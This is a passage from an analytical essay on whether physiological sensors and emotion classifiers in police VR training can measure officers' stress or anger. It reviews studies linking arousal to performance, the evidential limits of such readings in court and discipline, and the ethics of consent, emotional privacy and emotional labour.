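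Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. In Virginia, each officer spent about ten minutes in a debrief after the scenario, with a recording available to replay, but Muñoz and colleagues did not analyse those conversations. Researchers could pause the replay at several moments, some with a strong signal and some without, and ask the officer what he had felt at each one before showing him his sensor data. They should ask in private, without a commander present. If officers reported fear as often at moments without a strong signal as at moments with one, the system would have no basis for flagging strong signals as fear.

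## Whether an officer's bodily arousal predicts performance

A training system can avoid naming emotions by reporting only how stressed or aroused an officer is. Such a report is easier to support, because heart rate and skin conductance tend to rise with arousal. But the trainer still needs a reason to use the measurement, and the usual one is that too much stress makes officers perform worse. A trainer who can see that stress can adjust the scenario or coach the officer.

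### How a stress dashboard works

SHOTPROS, a police training project funded by the European Union, developed a stress dashboard for virtual reality training. *Calibrating Stress As A Physiology-Driven Approach to VR Training* (Uhl, Jaspers and Fankhänel, 2026) describes the general design, drawing on two military projects, TrainOps and EviS. Designers put stress cues into the scenario, such as loud noise or extra bystanders. Sensors record signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and software turns them into a stress measure on the instructor's screen. The instructor can use it to debrief the trainee or to make the scenario harder or easier. *Adaptive Virtual Environments based on Biofeedback* (Zechner, 2025) also describes scenarios that adapt to the trainee's stress and performance.

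The best argument for measuring stress is that trainers can't predict it from the script. Uhl and colleagues point out that people feel stressed when they think a situation demands more than they can handle, so an officer who finds a violent scenario artificial may feel little stress. Conversely, police recruits in *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses* had strong bodily stress responses, and shot inaccurately, even in a scenario meant to be mild. In *Heart Rate of Fire*, which used military shooting scenarios, heart-rate variability was about 6 per cent lower when participants did not have to fire. The researchers suggest that holding fire may be more mentally stressful, though a difference that small could also come from breathing.

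Polizei NRW, a German state police force, describes a chest belt that measures heart-rate variability, "i.e. the stress level". Officers wore it with bulletproof vests and computers on their backs while responding to a virtual attack on a furniture store. Exertion alone could lower their heart-rate variability, so a low reading does not necessarily indicate psychological stress.

### Virtual and live training in the Netherlands

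*Virtual reality training for police officers* (2023) compares the two kinds of training in 237 Dutch patrol officers with extra duties in a special intervention unit. The researchers had too few monitors for everyone, so the heart rate and movement results come from only 54 officers. Ratings of stress and mental effort come from 114.

In the live exercise, which lasted about 40 minutes, officers guarded a lawyer's office. About 25 minutes in, two men threw smoke bombs and started shooting. In virtual reality, the officers did three patrols around a building, each lasting about six minutes.

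| Average result | Live | Virtual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean heart rate (beats per minute) | 89 | 91 |
| Highest heart rate (beats per minute) | 137 | 126 |
| Movement (g, a unit of acceleration) | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mental effort (scale up to 150) | 46 | 53 |

The difference in mean heart rate was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Officers rated the two kinds of training about equally stressful.

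The researchers attribute the higher peak in live training at least partly to movement. Officers in the live exercise had to run to put on heavy protective gear when the shooting started, but they were told not to run in virtual reality. Heart rate is also more likely to reach an unusually high value at some point in a longer exercise. Using peak heart rate to compare stress in the two exercises could therefore badly mislead a trainer.

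The virtual reality headset may itself add stress. Officers who had more unpleasant effects in virtual reality, such as dizziness or headaches, also reported more stress. Stress caused by the headset is a reason to change the equipment rather than coach the officer.

An American study measured stress from saliva instead. Police1, a police news site, reported that stress responses to a virtual attack closely resembled those to a live one. Both studies suggest that virtual scenarios can be stressful enough for training, but neither shows that the most stressed officers perform worst.

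### Arousal in a lethal-force scenario

Baldwin and colleagues (2022), in *A Reasonable Officer*, tested whether arousal predicts performance in 122 officers. Each officer entered a room where a man was sitting near a knife. The man eventually held the knife to his own throat, then threw it down, pulled out a gun and fired. A bystander then suddenly raised a phone to film. Officers wore vests that would deliver an electric shock if the man shot them. Their heart rates averaged 75 beats a minute at rest and 129 during the scenario.

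Pairs of police trainers watched the videos and independently scored each officer on three scales. The researchers compared the scores with heart rate and with the SNS index, a software estimate of sympathetic activity based on the timing of heartbeats. The table shows the correlations for the critical phase, which ran from when the officer noticed the knife, or the man grabbed it, until the officer made physical contact with the man. A rater agreement of 1 would mean that the two trainers always gave the same score.

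| Performance score | Rater agreement | Correlation with peak heart rate | Correlation with SNS index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items from three published police measures | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| The agency's own checklist | 0.74 | −0.03 | −0.22 |
| STAR, an eight-item scale | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Average of the three | | 0.01 | −0.29 |

Heart rate was unrelated to performance. Officers with a higher SNS index did somewhat worse, but only the last two correlations remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With a correlation of −0.29, the index accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in overall scores. The link was strongest for the scale on which the raters agreed least, and the index is closely related to heart rate, which did not predict performance. The result therefore needs repeating before anyone builds a display around it.

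Training mattered much more than arousal. Average scores rose from 50 per cent among the least trained officers to 74 per cent among elite tactical officers, yet heart rate and the SNS index did not differ detectably between training levels. A trainer watching only these measures would have missed the biggest difference in skill. The raters may have recognised some of the elite officers, which could have widened the gap in scores.

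The SNS index was also related to one kind of shooting error. Fourteen officers shot the man while he was threatening only himself, and each extra point on the index was associated with 25 per cent higher odds of doing so. Baldwin and colleagues calculate that the odds were 5.7 times higher for the most aroused officer than for the least aroused. But odds ratios multiply with each point, so their model implies odds about 160 times higher across the 23-point range. Such an extreme figure suggests that 14 errors are too few to support predictions at the ends of the range. The critical phase also includes the time after the shot, so firing may have raised the index. The study found no such link for the 25 officers who shot the bystander with the phone.

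### Other studies and the best level of arousal

Marlatte, Di Nota and Andersen (2025), in *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance*, found the opposite pattern in 57 Canadian officers. In one scenario, a man was taking a knife away from his suicidal girlfriend, and seven officers wrongly shot him. Officers with higher peak heart rates were less likely to make this mistake (correlation of −0.37). The scenario lasted about 40 seconds on average, so a quick shot may have ended it before the officer's heart rate had time to rise.

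The same study suggests that arousal can accompany better performance on one task and worse performance on another. Officers whose hearts beat faster during the briefing understood the first scenario better (correlation 0.45), but they positioned themselves less well in a second scenario (−0.51). These correlations come from 40 and 34 officers, and the researchers tested many others, so some may be due to chance.

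Arble, Daugherty and Arnetz (2019), in *Differential Effects of Physiological Arousal Following Acute Stress on Police Officer Performance*, studied 17 Swedish officers who faced two armed robbers. Neither peak heart rate, which averaged 158 beats a minute, nor the change in the stress hormone cortisol was related to an expert's ratings of performance. A rise in antithrombin, a blood protein that prevents clots, was associated with better overall performance but worse verbal communication. The correlation with communication was −0.56 (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.82 to −0.11). This is relevant to de-escalation, which depends heavily on talking, but measuring antithrombin requires a blood sample, so a live display could not show it.

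Uhl and colleagues expect moderate stress to improve performance and excessive stress to impair it. A correlation can fail to detect this kind of curve. If officers at five evenly spaced levels of arousal score 50, 70, 80, 70 and 50, the correlation is zero even though their scores vary greatly with arousal. The curve could also help explain why Marlatte's team and Baldwin's team found opposite links between arousal and shooting errors. Peak heart rates averaged about 108 in the scenario with the girlfriend and 150 in the critical phase of Baldwin's scenario, so the two groups may have been on opposite sides of the best level.

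The curve relating arousal to performance can fit almost any result unless researchers say in advance where it peaks. *Stress-Activity Mapping*, a study of officers' heart rates on duty, leaves open whether an optimal range exists. Without knowing the range, a trainer who sees a heart rate of 150 beats a minute can't tell whether to make the scenario easier.

*An Exploration of De-escalation Behaviour and Physiological Arousal in Police Officers* (Doherty, 2024), a University of Twente thesis, offers some direct support for the curve. Sixteen officers took part in six virtual simulations and showed more de-escalation behaviour at medium arousal than at low or high arousal. But the most common of these behaviours was "verbal use of force", so more de-escalation behaviour was not necessarily better. A sample of 16 is also a weak basis for setting a target arousal level for other officers.

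### Training officers to control their heart rhythm

Biofeedback training teaches officers to raise their heart-rate variability, usually by breathing slowly and deeply. It does not depend on reading an emotion. The main question is whether officers do their job better after the training.

Judith Andersen, a co-author of the Canadian study, and her colleagues taught this skill to officers during threatening scenarios. Baldwin and colleagues report that the officers then had lower peak heart rates and recovered faster after a threat. Michela and colleagues cite a 2016 randomised trial by Andersen and Harri Gustafsberg as evidence of better decisions under stress, which is a more useful result than a lower heart rate. But a trial can credit the biofeedback itself only if the control group gets as much scenario practice.

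Classroom biofeedback has done less well in the Netherlands, where police officers surveyed generally disliked it and reported no substantial improvement in controlling stress, according to a survey cited in *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* (Michela, van Peer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers suspected that the classroom setting was partly to blame, so they built a game in which players shoot hostile zombies and spare friendly ones. The player's field of view narrows unless they breathe slowly, at about eight breaths a minute. Nine police trainers played ten sessions over four weeks. Eight improved their breathing control, and the skill carried over to sessions without feedback. Their decisions in the game also improved, but there was no control group, so ordinary practice may explain that improvement.

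The 2025 trial by Michela and colleagues tested a version that rewarded heart-rate variability directly. The researchers assigned 109 police trainers to groups according to their availability. The training group played nine sessions and the control group played one. Variability in the training group rose 32 per cent, from 40 ms in the first session to 53 ms in the last. There is good evidence that the feedback caused an increase. In session two, half the training group received it for the first time and averaged 60 ms, while the half still playing without it averaged 38 ms.

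Both groups then did a shooting task outside virtual reality. A radio message warned of a violent man, who appeared on a screen and took a phone out of his pocket. Variability was higher in the training group (59 ms against 44 ms), so the skill had carried over. But 43.4 per cent of the training group wrongly shot the man, compared with 40.4 per cent of the control group. Each person made only one such decision, so the difference is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 16 percentage points fewer wrong shots after training to 22 points more.

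Average heart rate during the task was also almost the same in both groups, at 87 and 88 beats a minute. The training group had learned to breathe in a way that increases heart rate variability, so a dashboard that treated high variability as low stress would have rated them as calmer, even though they made the same mistake about as often. The breathing technique may still prove useful, but the trial does not show that it improves shooting decisions.

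### Sensors and trained observers

Observers can assess performance directly, using scales such as DePICT. Marlatte's team, for example, found that only 27 per cent of officers positioned themselves appropriately in the first scenario and that only a third spoke to a frightened woman in the second. A trainer can act on these findings at once by telling the officer to step back or talk to the woman, whereas a heart trace doesn't show what the officer should do differently.

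Observers also make mistakes. Baldwin's raters were experienced trainers with four hours of extra preparation, yet their agreement on the STAR scale was only 0.52, and a third rater settled the differences. Arble's team relied on a single rater watching from a rooftop. Sensors could be worth adding if they revealed something observers miss, such as that an officer who seems composed is close to being overwhelmed.

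To be useful for predicting performance, measures of bodily arousal would have to add information that simpler sources don't provide. According to *Enhancing Operational Police Training in High Stress Situations with Virtual Reality*, the SHOTPROS system can record where trainees walk, what is in their line of sight and where they fire. Officers can also describe what happened. In *Virtual reality meets the police badge*, Frenkel and Strahler asked 59 German officers to record short spoken answers after each of three scenarios, and about half of what the officers said concerned where their attention had been.

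Baldwin's results give a rough idea of how much a sensor might add. Training level, years of service and the SNS index together explained 30 per cent of the variation in overall scores. The index contributed only about 3 percentage points of that, judging by the published regression. The researchers measured arousal and performance in the same scenario, so they did not test whether arousal predicts later performance. They also compared the index with officers' training and service records, not with what an observer would have noticed.

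A fairer test would use two scenarios. Observers would rate each officer in the first without seeing the sensor data, and researchers would build a model to predict performance in the second from those ratings and the simulator's records. They would then add the arousal readings and check whether predictions improved for officers whose data they had not used to build the model. Different observers should rate the second scenario, since the first group might repeat their earlier opinions.

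The dashboard needs a separate trial, because a reading could predict performance without helping trainers teach. Researchers could randomly assign trainers to work with or without the dashboard and compare their trainees' performance a month later. A third group of trainers could unknowingly see readings from a different officer. If their trainees improved as much as those whose trainers saw the correct readings, the benefit would not come from information about the officer's own arousal.

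## What a reading can prove about one officer

Most findings about arousal and performance are averages or correlations across groups, but a disciplinary panel or jury has to reach a decision about one officer at one moment. Legal scholars call applying group findings to one person "group to individual" inference. Even the correlation of −0.29 between the SNS index and performance in the study by Baldwin and colleagues is of little use for judging an individual. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two officers picked at random, the one with the higher reading would have performed worse only about 59 per cent of the time.

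### Two hypothetical error rates

A classifier labels individual moments, which looks closer to what a panel needs. Suppose that one flags 80 per cent of the moments when an officer is angry (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 80 per cent of the moments when he is not (its specificity, in the statistical sense). Suppose also that he is angry in 10 per cent of moments. These figures are invented, and the sensitivity is generous. The best facial model from the German prototype recognised only 23 per cent of deliberately angry expressions. This is the result for 1,000 moments:

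| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags are right, or 31 per cent. This is another example of Bayes' rule, since calm moments are so common that the false alarms they produce outnumber the correct flags. Raising the specificity to 95 per cent would make 64 per cent of flags right, and raising it to about 99 per cent would make 90 per cent right.

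The flag is still some evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 10 to 31 per cent. But a civil claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

False flags also add up over a session. In a second invented example, the software splits an eight-minute scenario into 96 five-second windows, and the officer is never angry. If the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of calm windows, it will flag him about five times on average (96 × 0.05 = 4.8). If the errors are independent, the chance of no flags is 0.95⁹⁶, or 0.7 per cent. Of 100 such officers, about two would have ten or more flags and about four would have one or none, so a supervisor who ranked them by flag count would be ranking them by chance.

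Real errors would come in clusters, because a tight strap or a long stretch of loud speech affects several windows in a row. The average would still be about five false flags, but an officer with eight in a row would seem to have been angry for 40 seconds. Even if errors were independent, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about one calm window in 1,900 to keep the chance of any false flag in a session below 5 per cent.

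### What a correct reading leaves open

Even if a flag is right and the officer was angry when the man in the scenario picked up the frying pan, the anger does not show that the officer intended to hurt anyone. He may have been angry with himself for not noticing the pan, or with the dispatcher who had told him the man was unarmed.

Bias is even harder to establish. A trainer might notice that an officer's skin conductance rises more with a Black virtual citizen than with a white one. A single pair of encounters is almost no evidence of bias, because the order, script and room temperature may also differ. Many matched encounters could establish a real difference in the officer's arousal, but the sensor still could not show whether hostility or worry about appearing prejudiced in front of an instructor caused it.

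Anger does not prove poor judgement. An angry officer can still make good decisions, such as keeping his distance, lowering his voice and giving the person he is facing time, while a calm one may shoot the wrong person. To test whether readings predict future conduct, researchers would have to follow officers for months or years and compare the readings with later complaints or uses of force, which neither Baldwin's team nor Muñoz's did.

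A reading taken in a simulator is also evidence of how the officer reacts in an unusual situation, which may differ from how he would react on the street. He knows that nobody will die, that an instructor is watching and that the man at the door is an actor or an animation. He may be less frightened than he would be on duty, or more irritated because the headset hurts. Polygraph research, which has a much longer record, has the same problem.

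### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, skin conductance, pulse and blood pressure, many of the same signals that the systems in police training use. The examiner infers deception from these signals, which also change for other reasons. The standard assessment is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government. It concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, but far from perfectly.

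That conclusion applied to people like those in the studies, who had no training in beating the test. The National Research Council was mainly concerned with screening employees, but it noted that there was little evidence on screening and that the vast majority of the evidence came from tests about specific incidents. Screening involves no particular event, so the examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information, and the employee may not know whether a truthful answer is yes or no. A score for "emotional regulation" over a whole training session has a similar problem, because there is no definite fact to check it against.

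The National Research Council also worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a polygraph test more accurate than most of the evidence supported. If the test were set to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent employees would also fail it. The Council judged polygraph accuracy too low to justify relying on the test for security screening in federal agencies.

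The National Research Council also pointed out that the consequences of lying in mock-crime experiments almost never match those in a real investigation. Practitioners argued that accuracy would therefore be higher in the field, but the Council found no convincing support for this and thought the studies were more likely to overstate accuracy than understate it. A simulator company could similarly argue that real danger produces stronger and clearer signals, but it would need field data to support this claim.

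A polygraph examiner has an easier task in some ways than someone trying to read an officer's emotions. The person being tested sits still, and the examiner compares responses to different questions within a few minutes. Investigators sometimes learn later whether the person lied, for example because someone else confesses. No one has a comparable way to learn whether an officer was angry at 14:03. But a training system that reports only arousal is used to support a weaker claim than a polygraph examiner makes, so the comparison is unfair to the system until someone concludes from the arousal that the officer was angry or has bad character.

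Courts have treated polygraph results warily. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman accused of using methamphetamine wanted to present a polygraph test that supported his denial, but a military rule of evidence banned all polygraph results. The Supreme Court upheld the ban eight to one, and its lead opinion noted that there was no consensus on whether the polygraph was reliable. Four justices in the majority doubted that a total ban was wise. Some American courts admit polygraph results in limited circumstances, often when both sides have agreed.

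Government employers have been less cautious. The National Research Council describes a Department of Energy polygraph programme that began in 1999 with about 1,300 employees in sensitive posts and added several thousand more a year later. Many police agencies still give the test to applicants, and the federal law that restricts it in private employment exempts public employers. An agency may argue that the test prompts applicants to admit things, which can be true even if the readings are poor evidence of lying. But an applicant who is wrongly failed may lose a career without any court examining the method. The same could happen to an officer whose emotion score keeps him out of a specialist unit.

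### The tests for expert evidence

In an American federal court, an expert who wanted to tell a jury that an officer was angry would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to juries.

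*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gives judges a flexible list of factors: whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. Some states use an older test based mainly on general acceptance.

A chest-strap recording of heart rate could do reasonably well on this list if someone had checked the signal, but an anger label would do badly. Researchers have published tests of emotion classifiers, but no one has measured an error rate for anger among officers in a de-escalation scenario. Laboratories also process the same signals in many different ways, and scientists disagree about whether anger has a recognisable bodily pattern. A judge could therefore admit the heart-rate recording and exclude the anger label.

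The German prototype shows how early this work is. Nierula and colleagues "intentionally refrain from providing a fixed instrumentation specification". That is sensible for a research project, but an expert witness would have to identify the version of the system that produced the reading and show that this version had been validated.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers a human expert who relies on software. It is less clear what happens when a party submits the software's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. A police instructor who printed out a red-flagged session report could be in the same position.

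The committee that Furman chairs drafted a new Rule 707 (unrelated to the military Rule 707 in *Scheffer*) to close this gap. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a law journal's commentary, says the aim was to hold evidence created by AI to the same standard as human experts. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version published for comment in August 2025, which applied the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "simple scientific instruments". A heart-rate monitor might have qualified for the exemption, but a classifier that turns heart rate into "frustration" almost certainly would not have.

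Commenters disagreed about whether courts needed the rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs.

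The committee's May 2026 revision of the draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the output would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The draft note lists "function creep", or using a system for a purpose its designers did not intend, among the dangers. An agency would be doing this if it used a coaching display to support a dismissal.

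Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May to consult technical experts before asking for further public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years. A September report from U.S. Courts (2026) still listed the rule as under consideration. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. For now, federal judges must use the existing rules, and Rule 707 would not bind state courts even if adopted.

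### How training data could reach a hearing or a trial

There is no well-known reported case in which a court has ruled on emotion readings from an officer's training. The rest of this section therefore applies general rules, and courts may treat such readings differently when a case arises.

A disciplinary hearing is probably the easiest place to use a reading as evidence against an officer, because hearing officers and arbitrators often do not apply the full rules of evidence. Suppose a citizen complains that an officer lost his temper, and the department produces a simulator report with three red flags for "self-regulation". It is possible that no judge has ever ruled on whether such flags are valid. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that before dismissing a public employee who has a legal right to keep his job, the employer must explain its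 evidence and let him respond. A useful explanation would have to cover how the software produces a flag and how often it is wrong, but the vendor may refuse to release those details.

In a civil suit over excessive force, the plaintiff could ask for the training data during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Information can be open to discovery even if a court would not admit it at trial. But under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the central question is whether a reasonable officer could have used that force in those circumstances, regardless of the officer's motives, so his anger in a simulator six months earlier has little bearing on the answer.

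An officer's state of mind can matter more in a criminal trial, such as when he claims he honestly feared for his life. Even then, the jury needs to know what he felt during the encounter rather than in training. Rule 404 generally prevents a party from arguing that because someone has a hot temper, he acted on it on a particular occasion. The rest of the training record would be more useful to a prosecutor. Video showing that the officer had practised this kind of encounter and knew to keep his distance could help prove what he had learned, without any reading of his emotions.

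A failure-to-train suit, by contrast, targets the city. *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) allows such a claim when inadequate training reflects deliberate indifference to people's rights and causes the injury. Courts usually expect a pattern of similar violations that should have warned the city. A claimant might argue that the city was warned when the simulator flagged the same officer in six sessions, and that nobody then retrained him. The claimant would be using the flags mainly to show what the city had been told, rather than whether the officer was really angry.

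The city could reply that flags with a high false-alarm rate gave it no warning. That reply would be awkward if the city had bought the system to identify officers who needed help. It would be more convincing if the agency had written down at the start what the flags could be used for and how instructors should check them. One officer's poor training does not normally make a city liable, so six flags for one man would be a weak case by themselves.

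### What prosecutors may have to disclose

Officers testify in ordinary prosecutions, so their training data could come up in cases that have nothing to do with misconduct. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) applies this to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) makes prosecutors responsible for favourable evidence known to the police working on the case, although it is less clear that this includes files held by a training unit that did not work on the case.

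An anger flag can't show whether an officer is telling the truth, but a defence lawyer might still want it if the defendant claims that the officer started the fight. A more troubling case would be an officer who told his instructor in the debrief that he had felt calm when the display had shown high arousal. Someone could treat the difference as evidence that he lied, even though he may have felt calm while his hands sweated. The simulator would then be used as a polygraph, without the questions asked in a polygraph test.

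The closest Supreme Court decision is *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995), in which prosecutors had not disclosed that a witness failed a polygraph. The Court found no *Brady* violation, because state law made the result inadmissible even for questioning the witness, and it was only speculation that disclosure would have changed the verdict. Prosecutors might not have to disclose an emotion reading that no court would admit, for the same reason. Lower courts disagree, however, about whether prosecutors must disclose inadmissible material that could lead a defence lawyer to admissible evidence.

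If an instructor writes that an officer drew his gun on an unarmed man and then denied it, the note may have to be disclosed whatever the sensors showed. Agencies therefore need to be able to find these records, and a court could penalize an agency that deletes them once a lawsuit is likely.

### When a reading could support other evidence

The best reply to these objections is that evidence rarely has to prove a case alone. The classifier with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity is four times as likely to flag an officer who is angry as one who is not (0.8/0.2). If video and witnesses have already put the probability of anger at 50 per cent, a flag moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and raises the probability to 80 per cent.

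This is a fair point, but the calculation assumes that the flag is independent of the witnesses' accounts. If the officer shouted, the witnesses and the classifier may both be responding to the shout, and a panel that counted both would count the shout twice.

Readings are stronger evidence when nobody needs to infer an emotion from them. If an officer collapses during a scenario and claims compensation, his heart-rate trace is directly relevant. A trace could also support an officer's claim that he had been exhausted since the second flight of stairs.

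Anyone who relied on an emotion label, even as supporting evidence, would need at least the following. Several of these come from the draft note to Rule 707.

- **Validation in similar conditions.** The developer should have tested the same version of the system on new officers who walked, talked and wore the same equipment, with reports of what they felt that did not depend on the sensors. The people in the training data should resemble the officer in question.
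- **Error rates for the decision at hand.** These should include false alarms per session as well as per window, the share of flags that are right at a realistic rate of anger, and separate results for different groups of officers. If 300 independent calm moments produce no false flags, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1 per cent. Since moments from one officer resemble each other, 300 windows from a few people would not be enough.
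- **Complete records.** The agency should keep the raw signals, the baseline, the video, the software version and settings, any periods of poor contact, and a log of who changed or deleted anything. Another analyst should be able to reproduce the flag.
- **Independent access.** Researchers with no stake in the product should have evaluated it, and the officer's own expert should be able to examine it.
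- **The officer's account.** Someone should have asked him what he felt before showing him the display, and should have recorded the answer.

Furman's committee also suggests that judges consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. A disciplinary panel could give itself the same warning.

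## Ethical objections to assessing officers by their emotions

Better validation would make emotion readings stronger evidence, but it would not settle whether a police agency should collect them. Officers have private lives, and trainees depend on the people who would see their results. On the other hand, officers carry weapons and can detain people who did not choose which officer would respond.

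The case for monitoring officers' emotions starts with people with mental illness. Muñoz and colleagues cite research showing that police use more force, including lethal force, against them than against others. If emotion readings improved de-escalation training, preventing a death would matter far more than an officer's dislike of wearing a sensor. But officers can practise scenarios without sensors, and there is no good evidence yet that emotion readings improve the training.

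Existing training also has faults that sensors might help to correct. Nierula and colleagues describe instructors' feedback as subjective and often late, and point out that officers find it hard to notice their own unconscious habits. The ten officers in Virginia thought monitoring would be particularly useful for managing stress and for learning which bodily responses go with successful de-escalation. However, the survey items that Muñoz and colleagues list are about learning, not grading or who may see the data, so the answers do not show that officers would agree to be assessed this way.

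### Consent under command

Consent does little to justify a practice unless the person could have refused without serious consequences. A recruit who needs an instructor's approval to graduate may doubt that he can refuse, even if the instructor never threatens him.

In Virginia, the department's own instructor offered the session as voluntary. The officers signed consent forms, and the ethics boards of two universities approved the study. But a police instructor watched every session, and team commanders were invited to stay, scored the officers' skills and led the debriefs. According to the article, ten officers were invited and ten took part, so apparently nobody declined. They may simply have been interested, and eight were trainers themselves, who are probably harder to pressure than recruits. Readers can't tell from the article whether anyone felt obliged to take part.

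Workers elsewhere have described more obvious pressure. In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew that their employers used software to infer their emotions. A call-centre worker said that everyone had to sign a consent form for camera tracking to keep their jobs, and that a colleague who did not sign willingly had to leave.

The best reply is that agencies do not rely on consent for everything they require. Officers cannot opt out of firearms qualification, because the public has a strong interest in whether they can shoot safely. That is fair, but a firearms test measures something the job clearly needs. An agency that makes emotion scoring compulsory has to show that the scores also measure something the job needs, and it could not do this on present evidence. If it calls the scoring voluntary instead, it has to let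 officers refuse without consequences.

### Emotional privacy

An agency can reasonably demand that an officer be patient with a difficult person. The privacy objection is that the agency has no similar claim on what the officer feels at the time.

Several of the workers made this distinction themselves. A social worker did not mind staff surveys, because she could choose what to answer, but she objected to an employer inferring her feelings from her body's responses. An immigration officer said it was unsafe for officers to voice their feelings about changes at work, and he feared that emotion AI would expose those who disagreed. A police officer might have the same worry about wearing sensors in a scenario about a protest against the police.

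Defenders can reply that instructors already watch officers' faces and guess at their feelings, although an officer can control his face to some extent and his sweating much less. A better reply is that the public has a greater interest in an armed officer's state of mind than in a call-centre worker's. That could justify recording him during an exercise, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the recording afterwards.

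Stored recordings may also contain clues about an officer's health. An electrocardiogram can show an irregular heart rhythm. Resting heart rate usually rises during pregnancy, so an agency that kept an officer's baselines for months might notice a change before she had told anyone. Some medicines reduce sweating or slow the heart. An unusually strong reaction to a scenario involving a child could hint at a past trauma.

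Most of these clues are weak because, like a fast heartbeat taken as a sign of fear, they can have other causes. Poor sleep or a cold, for example, could also raise an officer's resting heart rate. The weakness of the clues does little to protect officers, because a supervisor can act on a wrong guess as easily as on a right one. The supervisor might order a fitness-for-duty evaluation, in which a doctor or psychologist assesses whether the officer can work safely. This can prevent harm if the officer is unwell, but unless there are signs of immediate danger, it would be fairer to show the officer the reading first and let him seek advice.

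Removing names may not protect officers in a small unit. The Virginia article lists each officer's age range, ethnicity, education and years of service under an identification number. It uses the same numbers to report who drew a gun and who had the highest heart rates. Colleagues could probably recognise some of the officers, even though the researchers withheld the underlying data to meet the department's privacy requirements.

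### Which feelings are the right ones

Someone has to decide how much arousal counts as "well regulated" before MILO's software can show a green score. The Virginia questionnaire included the phrase "ideal body responses for conflict de-escalation", but nobody has established what those responses are.

Rewarding officers for staying calm, the obvious choice, would not ensure that they act fairly or lawfully. A calm officer may mock a man in a level voice or search his kitchen without any legal ground, and a frightened officer may still act with restraint. In some situations, calm may be the wrong response. If a scenario shows a colleague beating a handcuffed prisoner, an officer who gets angry and steps in has reacted better than one who watches with a steady pulse. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan has argued that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it is counterproductive.

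Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, warns that institutions may start to judge a teacher on whether she felt irritated instead of how well she contained her irritation. A police agency could make the same mistake by marking down an officer who feels afraid but shows restraint, even though the training is meant to teach him to control his fear.

The German prototype could make this mistake within the scenario itself. In the hypothetical case that Nierula and colleagues describe, the officer's skin conductance helps trigger the virtual citizen's retreat. A real citizen could hear a loud voice and see crossed arms but could not detect a rise in skin conductance. An officer who hid his frustration well might therefore see the virtual man back away when a real one would have stayed.

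People also disagree about how to show feelings. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) uses the term "emotional imperialism" for a dominant group imposing its emotional norms on a marginalised group and treating that group's own norms as inferior. An autistic officer who speaks in a flat tone may care a great deal about the person in front of him. In *Emotional Injustice*, Pismenny, Eickers and Prinz use "emotional injustice" to cover both the unjust treatment of emotions and the use of emotions to treat people unjustly. An agency would risk both if it marked this officer's manner as a fault and denied him a post because of it.

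The best reply goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished people who do the right thing gladly from those who have to overcome contrary feelings. An agency might reasonably prefer officers who do it gladly, because an officer who has to suppress contempt on every call may fail at the end of a double shift. This is a good reason to care about contempt, but the systems in the police studies do not measure it.

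Grading what officers say and do avoids much of the problem. Behavioural standards can also be wrong, but people can argue openly about whether an officer should have lowered their voice or offered the person a choice.

### Learning to satisfy the sensor

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in 1983 for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. Police officers already do a lot of this. Monitoring their emotions may add to it, because they would have to produce the right readings as well as treat the citizen properly.

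Some of the workers interviewed were already doing this. A customer service representative described software that prompted her to smile more when she did not sound cheerful enough. A teacher controlled her face and voice so that the software would not detect stress. Her employer used its readings to tell teachers how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned them that they might not be rehired. Roemmich and colleagues found that people used emotional labour both to comply and to keep their real feelings private.

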